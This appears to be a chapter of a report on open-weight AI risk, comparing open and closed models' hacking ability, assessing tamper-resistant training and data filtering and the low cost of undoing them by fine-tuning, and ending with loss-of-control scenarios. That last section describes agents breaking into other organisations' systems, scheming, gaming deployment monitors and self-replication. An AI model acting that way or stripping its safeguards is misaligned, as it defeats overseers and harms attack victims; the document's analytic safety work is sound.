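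## How quickly released models reach dangerous cyber capability

Hacking is easier to test than biology. Within a few days, researchers can build a simulated company network, tell a model to attack it and record how far it gets. They can also give closed and open-weight models the same test and measure how long the open ones take to catch up. Defenders can use this lag to estimate roughly when a capability they see in a closed model will be available to everyone.

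### How to measure a lag

To measure a lag, a researcher chooses a test and a score, then compares two dates:

Lag = date the first open-weight model reached the score − date the first closed model reached it

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on this index. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so by this measure K2.6 was five months behind. The lag is more than eight months if it is counted from the last closed record that K2.6 beat, which was GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025.

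The lag at one level of capability is also a poor measure of how far ahead the best closed models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with a similar score on a different general index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

The measured lag depends even more on the choice of test. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, cites an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 from early 2026. On structured security tasks, the model was competitive with closed models released at most about two months earlier. It lagged further behind at finding and exploiting software flaws.

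Long attacks tend to widen the gap between models because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same chance of success at each. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps will complete 72% of its attacks, but one that succeeds at 95% will complete only 19%. The two models would score four points apart on a test of single steps.

### The UK AI Security Institute's study

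In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of this kind, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when that model was released.

The researchers first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or defeating weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight usually require more than ten years in the field, and the other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

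GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of February. V4-Pro, released in April, matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November. These lags were four and five months, compared with the six to ten months found in the Institute's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

The second test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

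The open-weight models did worse on long attacks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. V4-Pro did not match Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. The Institute's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag on these attacks.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, favours the explanation that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. A single difficult step would explain the stall equally well. Clark also co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because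 it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The researchers did not tune their setup to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. The study covers only hacking, and they warn against drawing conclusions from it about other capabilities. In biology, for example, open-weight models could lag by more or less than four months.

### What an attempt costs

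The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertise.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length attempt on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| A short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |

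These are running costs in the entry-cost formula. They are approximate because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, and someone using their own hardware would pay a different amount.

The last row is the most useful comparison for an attacker with a simple target, because both models always succeeded and V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much. The $1.19 price of a network attempt is less impressive, since V4-Pro did not get very far. But an attacker could try a thousand targets for $1,190, and one who needs only a single badly protected company among them can accept a high failure rate.

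### Why a general index moved the other way

On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026, compared with Epoch's previous estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

For each day in the period, they calculated the lag by taking the best open-weight model then available and finding the last date on which the closed record-holder was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they re-estimated them many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the re-estimates. If they had required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would have been six months, two months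 longer than under their rule. That difference is twice the increase they report.

AISI's figures and Epoch's can move in opposite directions because a general index mixes many skills. Suppose an index averages the lag of open-weight models across four equally weighted fields. The lag in hacking falls from eight months to five, while the lag in each of the other three fields grows from two months to four. The average rises from 3.5 months to 4.25, even though hacking capability has become more widely available. Epoch's index combines scores, not lags, but the overall lag it shows can grow for a similar reason.

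The two studies also covered different models and measured the lag differently. Epoch's study period ended on 28 May, before GLM-5.2 came out. AISI measured the lag on the day an open-weight model was released, when it is shortest. If the next strong open-weight model takes four months to appear, a five-month lag grows to nine, and a daily average includes that growth.

Neither change is firmly established. The narrowing that AISI reports rests on two models and on earlier results that it has not published in detail. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. AISI's figure is the better guide to the danger from hacking because it measures hacking directly.

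### A prediction and what happened

The Institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would do the same between August and November. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in June that Andrew Strait of the Institute thought open models might be five to seven months behind and expected them to match Mythos within months.

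It happened slightly early. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test first published on 23 July, reports that Kimi K3 finished the network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later did. The lag for this milestone was therefore between three and four months.

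A single success is an unreliable milestone, though. A model with a 10% chance of finishing each attempt has a 35% chance of failing all ten, while a weaker model with a 3% chance would still finish at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

Kimi K3 also did not match Mythos Preview overall. The joint assessment included ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The table adds the Institute's April results for Mythos Preview and an ExploitBench score from a social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

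| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | Leading US models, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 28.5 |
| Attempts completed, out of 10 | None | 1 | 3 | 6 or 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% | 76% |

The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, whereas the leading US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. So the lag behind Mythos Preview in developing attacks on browser software had already passed three months in July and was still growing. The security company Irregular reached a similar verdict in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It described Kimi K3 as much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long operations, but the model solved none of the challenges in the company's hardest set.

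In their joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI judge that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. Real companies may be harder targets, because The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers put there on purpose.

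By November, at least one open-weight model was close to a restricted closed one on some attacks. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax, drawing on WIRED, a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners, achieved 81%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. If the totals are simple averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead in the easier one, by about 78% to 75%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

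These results do not show whether, by the end of November, any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at the kind of work ExploitBench tests. An open-weight model did finish the network, as originally predicted. A broader prediction that an open-weight model would equal Mythos Preview at hacking had not come true by July, and it is unclear whether it has since.

### The next interval

Closed models have since passed a much harder test. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated network with strong security and no way in built on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Experts had spent five months building the network and had expected it to remain difficult for much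 longer.

A typical successful run cost $168 with the newer model and $429 with the older one, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test was in some ways easier than attacking a well-run company, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

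Adding four to seven months to the announcement date suggests that an open-weight model will do the same between April and July 2027. According to Fakti, the Institute similarly forecast that comparable open-weight models may appear in 2027. This prediction is less certain than the one for The Last Ones, because the network Kimi K3 finished had a planned route through it. The Astra models had to find their own way in and build some of their own tools, which is closer to the work Kimi K3 did badly. AISI also cautioned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made since April.

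### What defenders can do in the meantime

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability from a model that nobody monitors.

Some evidence suggests that giving defenders early access to models works. In April, Anthropic gave 13 large American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, early access to Mythos Preview. A paper, summarised in a post in Mediafax's article, compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies without access. The 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws per company each month than expected, on a base of 29. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to 32. Outside researchers who had been searching their software moved on to other companies' products, so the benefit may have spread.

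At that rate, four months of early access would produce about 1,900 extra disclosures across the 13 companies. The true effect may be much smaller. Anthropic chose the companies, which may already have been unusually good at security. When the paper compared them with 26 large companies outside China, the gain fell to about 40%, which would mean about 600 extra disclosures in four months. The paper also counted flaws that companies disclosed, whether or not customers had patched them.

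Defenders can run out of time if patching is slow. In the exposure formula used earlier, a four-month lag gives defenders with early access a head start of about 120 days. If a flaw takes 60 days to find, fix and patch everywhere, defenders finish well before attackers get the model. If a hospital needs a year to update a machine and attackers need ten days to prepare once they have the model, the machine is open to attack for almost eight months.

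Most organisations will not get early access to the strongest models, but they can still make themselves harder to attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises them to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be on it, fix flaws within hours instead of days, watch continuously for intruders, keep tested backups and disconnect old equipment that nobody can patch. Haigh admits that none of this advice is new.

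IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used known weaknesses, which suggests that the old security advice still applies. They did nothing that an ordinary criminal could not have done before, but they worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply. The article does not name the models they used, so the rise is not evidence against open weights in particular. It does suggest that cheap, moderately capable models can cause trouble well before they match the best closed ones.

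### What could lengthen the lag

When a capability requires a large model, people with little money may have to wait for a smaller model to reach the same level. But a model's size does not delay the release of its weights, so it does not change the lag as AISI measures it.

Limits on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, might have more effect. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in developing attacks. A plausible reason is that a distilled model can learn only from the answers its developer collected. If a closed model's filters block requests to build working attacks, a developer copying it can collect many examples of ordinary programming but few of the most dangerous work. Restricting the strongest hacking models to approved partners should also make them harder to copy, though developers could still train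 the same skills independently. The Geek's article on the Vals test, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, suggests that access limits may work less well than closed developers expected.

Open-weight developers can lengthen the lag most directly by holding models back or making them worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's 24 October announcement that it had limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. But The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, and that nobody had independently verified the results.

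If Moonshot's figures are right, the restrictions slowed the rise in the cyber capability that anyone can download but did not stop it. Moonshot could meet its aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" and still publish the best open-weight hacking model in the world, because that frontier includes closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. A promise not to exceed the best existing open-weight model would do more to preserve open-weight models' lag behind closed ones, though it would bind only Moonshot.

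## Whether dangerous capability can be kept out of released weights

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before it published the weights. If developers could do this reliably, they could release a model's useful abilities without the dangerous ones, and much of the argument over misuse would disappear. Researchers have tried two main approaches. Tamper-resistant training makes a model's safeguards survive further training. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it and an attacker has nothing to recover.

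Neither approach can guarantee that a dangerous capability stays out of a model, because someone with the weights, enough computing power and the right data can teach the model whatever its developer left out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and think developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble for most attackers.

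### Training against simulated attacks

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a batch of text. Ordinary refusals fail after a handful of steps.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards last for hundreds. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), rehearses the attack during training. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and suppressed its knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking with an existing technique. They then repeated this cycle 750 times:

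1. Simulate attackers who fine-tune the model on hazardous text for 64 steps.
2. Measure how confidently the attacked model predicts hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would leave it less confident.
4. In the same adjustment, keep the model's handling of harmless text close to what it was.

For biology and hacking, the training program minimised

4 × confidence about hazardous text after the attack + damage to harmless text

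An older approach tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When the researchers tested it, the model learned to produce huge errors during the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. Training the model to be uncertain instead eventually produced a defense that held up throughout the simulated attack.

The researchers tested TAR on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to, but not the same as, the knowledge needed for weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 different attacks on the biology model and 24 on each of the others. The attacks were typically 500 steps long.

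| Subject | Unprotected model | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

The attackers recovered most of the suppressed knowledge from models protected by earlier methods, but little from those protected by TAR. However, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few companies would accept in a model that has to compete with others. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the protected model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

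Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks unlike those used in training still succeeded against TAR. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies found TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues find that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning have also failed against forms of tampering that require fewer resources.

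### Leaving hazardous text out of training

When developers suppress knowledge that a model has already learned, much of it seems to remain recoverable. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, therefore tried to prevent a model from learning the knowledge at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

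The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts and by another model, then checks the rest and discards those it classifies as hazardous. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

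The researchers also tried a cruder version that discarded every document the word search flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage, many of them harmless.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A business could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally making it dangerous.

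The researchers tested the filtered models' general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense, and measured no overall loss in these unrelated abilities. That is a much better result than TAR's, but the tests were mostly standard exams. O'Brien and colleagues warn that discarding so much text may affect a model in ways that such tests miss, and working biologists would be the first to notice any such effects.

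The experiment also had less knowledge to remove than a modern model would contain. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of WMDP's biology questions, whereas the unprotected Llama model in the TAR study scored 70.5%. The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP questions, so they also used versions that are harder to guess. They designed the attacks on their own filter, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

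### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models each question with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Someone who runs such a model can therefore supply information that filtering removed by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of papers.

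The researchers then combined filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that trains a model to disrupt its own processing of hazardous text. These models often failed to answer even when given the abstract. But no defence in the study worked when attackers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied to them, but this weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. Their questions were also easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result does not show that a filtered model could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan or recognise which were wrong. Human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct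 test of this in large models. Such a test would compare filtered and unfiltered models on difficult research tasks, with the same search tools, and would measure the value of filtering much better than an exam.

### What the resistance costs in money

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot of work, but a computer does it. A standard estimate for the computation needed to train a model is

Computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

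Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to change the weights. The attack on the filtered models trained 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, so it took an estimated 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, calculations.

An Nvidia H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at top speed. If it averaged 40% of that, the attack would take about nine chip-hours and cost $22 at the earlier rate of $2.50 per chip-hour. The researchers' attack ran for about 17 hours on two of these chips, which is 34 chip-hours or $85, so their setup averaged about a tenth of the chips' top speed.

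The table repeats the calculation for larger models, assuming an attacker would again use 305 million tokens. It includes K3.1 Pro only because of its size.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Cost at 40% of top speed | Cost at the experiment's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* model | 6.9 billion | $22 | $85 |
| A typical 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | $220 | $860 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | $330 | $1,300 |

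The largest model would also need several linked servers. Nobody knows whether 305 million tokens is a sensible figure for large models. Large models often learn more from each example, so an attacker might need less text.

The filter withstood an $85 attack, so a successful one would cost more. The upper limit is the cost of training a similar model from scratch, since no attacker would pay more than that to repair a filtered one. The original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack, which would cost about $150,000 at the same training speed. For this small model, the computing cost of restoring the missing knowledge is therefore between $85 and about $150,000. Even the lower figure is well above the $9 it cost to weaken gpt-oss-120b's refusals.

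O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more for very little money, and they do not claim that the computing cost would stop anyone. Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of this length may cost only tens of dollars.

### Why the data may cost more than the computing

An attacker can remove a model's refusals with only a few dozen examples, but to put knowledge back into a filtered model, they need that knowledge in written form.

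The attackers in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment used a ready-made collection of biology papers. Its creators reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, about 2,400 times the cost of the computing for the attack. Because that sum also covered chemistry, hacking and the exam questions, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data alone might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of experts' time. Hazardous material would probably be harder to collect than these fairly harmless papers. An attacker would also need an expert to check it, and someone with that expertise would need the model's help less.

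This barrier is highest for a lone novice, the person biosecurity experts most fear a model could help. It would hardly hinder a state weapons programme with its own scientists and records.

The barrier may also weaken over time. Once someone has collected the data, others can copy it and use it on every later model. A biology company could also retrain a filtered model for legitimate research and publish the result, much as METR feared with gpt-oss. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed. They also say nobody yet understands how the effort of assembling hazardous data relates to how much a model learns from it.

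### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best when an ability depends on precise facts that appear in few documents. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons is like this. A model is unlikely to work out from novels, news and computer code how a particular virus mutates, so a developer can remove the specialist papers and leave most other abilities intact.

Hacking depends much more on general programming skill. To repair a program that accepts more data than it has room for, a model has to recognise the mistake and understand what could go wrong. An attacker needs the same understanding to exploit the mistake. The model learns this from ordinary code, bug reports and published fixes. If a developer removed all of these from the training data, the model would become a worse programmer, and programming is one of the main reasons people pay for models.

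An attacker can also create training data more easily for hacking than for biology, where someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a method works. A computer can automatically check whether an attempt to break into a practice system succeeded, so a model can learn from its own attempts.

Tests of knowledge can hide this difference. TAR lowered scores about as effectively in hacking as in biology, but the hacking test was multiple-choice, and a model can fail such a test and still write good exploits. Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws is more informative. On that test, the restricted K3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of the unrestricted version's score. Moonshot may have removed less than it could to protect the model's programming ability, or it may have been unable to remove much more without harming that ability.

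Developers might still be able to favour defenders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests that some skills may help defenders more than attackers, such as sorting vulnerability reports, detecting intruders and strengthening systems, while exploiting flaws and evading detection may help attackers more. The company offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to study questions such as whether fine-tuning can improve the defensive skills while barely improving the offensive ones. It presents this as a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is correct, an attacker could train the model further in the offensive skills after release.

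Filtering also seems to work poorly at preventing harmful behaviour. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no rare facts, and a model can learn to do both from almost any large collection of text. In some studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues add that removing an entire scientific field seems to last better than removing a narrow topic within it. A developer may therefore have to make the model worse at much of virology to keep out a few dangerous techniques.

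### Modules that a developer can remove

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid that loss for people with a legitimate need. The researchers, mostly from the software company AE Studio, with two from Anthropic, add small modules to a model, each reserved for one sensitive subject. In their main experiment, training on virology text always changed the virology module but changed the shared weights only about half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collected in the module.

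A developer can then delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on a closed service for approved biologists. Ordinary filtering would require a separate training run for each version. The researchers used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and produced the equivalent of five filtered models for about the cost of training one.

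The researchers also tested how well filtering works as models grow from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the missing subjects but stayed close on the others. The modular models followed the same pattern. The researchers tentatively suggest that small models mostly learn how language works, which they can learn from any text, while large models learn more specialist facts, which they cannot learn without the relevant papers.

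Modules helped most when the labels were incomplete. The researchers hid the labels on half of the training data, so the filter let unlabelled hazardous text through. The filtered model then predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. The modular model did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, which still reflects considerable knowledge. The modules seem to have absorbed much of the unlabelled text on their subjects, which is useful because any filter for real web data will miss some documents.

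In his July post on open weights, Amodei mentioned this work as one of several possible ways to make open models safer. AE Studio (2026) publicised the endorsement, and its chief executive said that the stripped model "behaved as if it never learned that information", even under attack. But the researchers tested only small attacks, using about half a million tokens to try to restore the model's knowledge of each subject, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

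The hacking results are also less reassuring than they look. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the shared part of the model learned general code. Deleting the module therefore removed what the papers taught, but probably little of the programming skill an attacker would use. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

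### The problems still open in 2026

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Several of them also wrote *Deep Ignorance*, so their paper is not an independent judgement of filtering, but they are open about its gaps. A filter has to work across many languages and on images as well as text. If it fails, the developer may find out only at the end of an expensive training run. Researchers also cannot yet predict when a model will work out something dangerous from harmless documents.

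Teaching a model falsehoods has not solved the problem either. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite biology papers with false information and added the rewritten papers to the training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

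Developers could instead keep part of a model on their own servers and release the rest. Every answer would then require repeated communication between the two parts, which is slow, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. Developers could also publish a model in encrypted form and process encrypted requests for it through their own service, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a leading model. Users could not run either kind of model independently, so Casper and colleagues treat them as possible stages before an open release.

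### Filtered models in public use

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that the larger version had more than three million downloads a month, and they describe the filtering as ineffective. They cite OpenAI's own study, in which the model performed about as well as o3 on several biology tests after malicious fine-tuning. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a less thorough filter could leave much of the knowledge in place. But OpenAI did not publish enough detail for outsiders to determine what went wrong.

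The UK AI Security Institute noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind and Meta had also reported exploring filtering, again without describing their methods or results. K3.1 Pro is much larger than gpt-oss, but Moonshot's restrictions concern hacking, where filtering is least likely to work. No leading open-weight model appears to use tamper-resistant training. Thinking Machines wrote in July 2026 that using data selection or later training to reduce dangerous capabilities was "an active research question rather than an established solution".

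Even perfect filtering of new models cannot remove the biological knowledge in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, because people will keep their copies. Filtering can still keep future models from making more advanced knowledge public, as long as every developer that publishes a stronger model filters well.

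## Whether open weights add to the risk of losing control of AI

The dangers discussed so far begin with a person who wants a model's help to cause harm, but an AI system can also do harm that nobody asked for. Loss of control means that a system acts outside anyone's direction and people cannot readily stop it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel used a similar definition in September 2026, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

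The worry about losing control of AI is mostly about agents, which are programs that let a model run commands, browse the web and use accounts over many steps. Publishing a model's weights might raise this risk even if nobody who downloaded them meant any harm, because it could make agents more likely to overstep their instructions or harder to stop once they had.

### Carelessness, deliberate release and self-spreading

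A careless operator gives an agent too much access and too little supervision. For example, a small company might let an agent manage its servers overnight and find in the morning that the agent had broken into a supplier's system to finish a task.

Someone might also set an agent loose on purpose, with instructions to earn money and keep itself running. They might do this out of malice, curiosity, or a belief that AI systems deserve to be free.

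An AI system might even copy its weights to new machines and run them there without being told to. Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken out of their confinement and into other organisations' systems. He considers a full escape still hypothetical, though perhaps near. The incidents so far look most like carelessness by the AI companies and testers operating the agents.

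### When nobody can switch off every copy

If a closed model starts to misbehave, its developer can stop serving it, and every agent that depends on it stops too. With an open-weight model, each operator has to notice the problem and stop their own copy. An operator who is paying attention can usually do this easily by turning off the machine. This safeguard fails if nobody is watching or if the system has already started copies elsewhere.

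In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which events could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to control training, because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would also have to watch the small clusters that could run it. If its weights are public, those clusters could be anywhere. He therefore classifies releasing such a model's weights as almost impossible to reverse.

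But he gives the same rating to training the model. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and no government could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. In his view, a closed developer could do much of the damage without publishing anything. A release would worsen the problem by extending it from a few known companies to everyone with a suitable server.

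Flaws also spread with the weights. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, an unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them. Their examples of such flaws include a model's ability to game the monitoring of a deployed system.

Open-weight models can be used widely. In the week after DeepSeek released its October version of V4.1-Flash, the model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model on the platform, according to Fangcun AI figures in The Straits Times. OpenRouter gives developers access to many models. Its users were easy to reach because a hosting company can replace a faulty model just as a closed developer can, so the difficulty of replacing one is confined to private copies.

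### Restraints other than refusal

Besides training models to refuse dangerous requests, developers train them to stay within their permissions, report honestly on their work and let people shut them down. Much of this training comes late, as refusal training does, so cheap modifications that weaken refusals might weaken these restraints too.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports a significantly lower rate of scheming in the released version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 than in an early version. If late training can reduce scheming, further training can presumably bring it back.

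This could happen without the operator intending it. The Safety Gap study found that fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened refusals. A company that adapts a model for its own work might weaken other restraints in the same way without noticing.

But that study measured refusals and did not show that modified models resist shutdown or exceed their permissions more often. Removing refusals could even have the opposite effect, since a model that refuses nothing may also be less likely to resist an order to stop. Abliteration also had the side effect of changing how two models made economic decisions, but in opposite directions, which is a reason not to assume that every modification makes a model harder to control.

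### Copying without theft

A closed model would need to obtain its own weights, which its developer guards, before it could spread by itself. Anyone, including an AI agent, can download the weights of an open model.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two open-weight models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, had crossed a "red line" by creating running copies of themselves. Others disputed how much this meant, because the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and had given them the tools to do it. A program that copies a folder and starts the program inside it does something similar. The experiment did not test whether a model would try this unprompted, or whether it could keep a copy running on someone else's computer.

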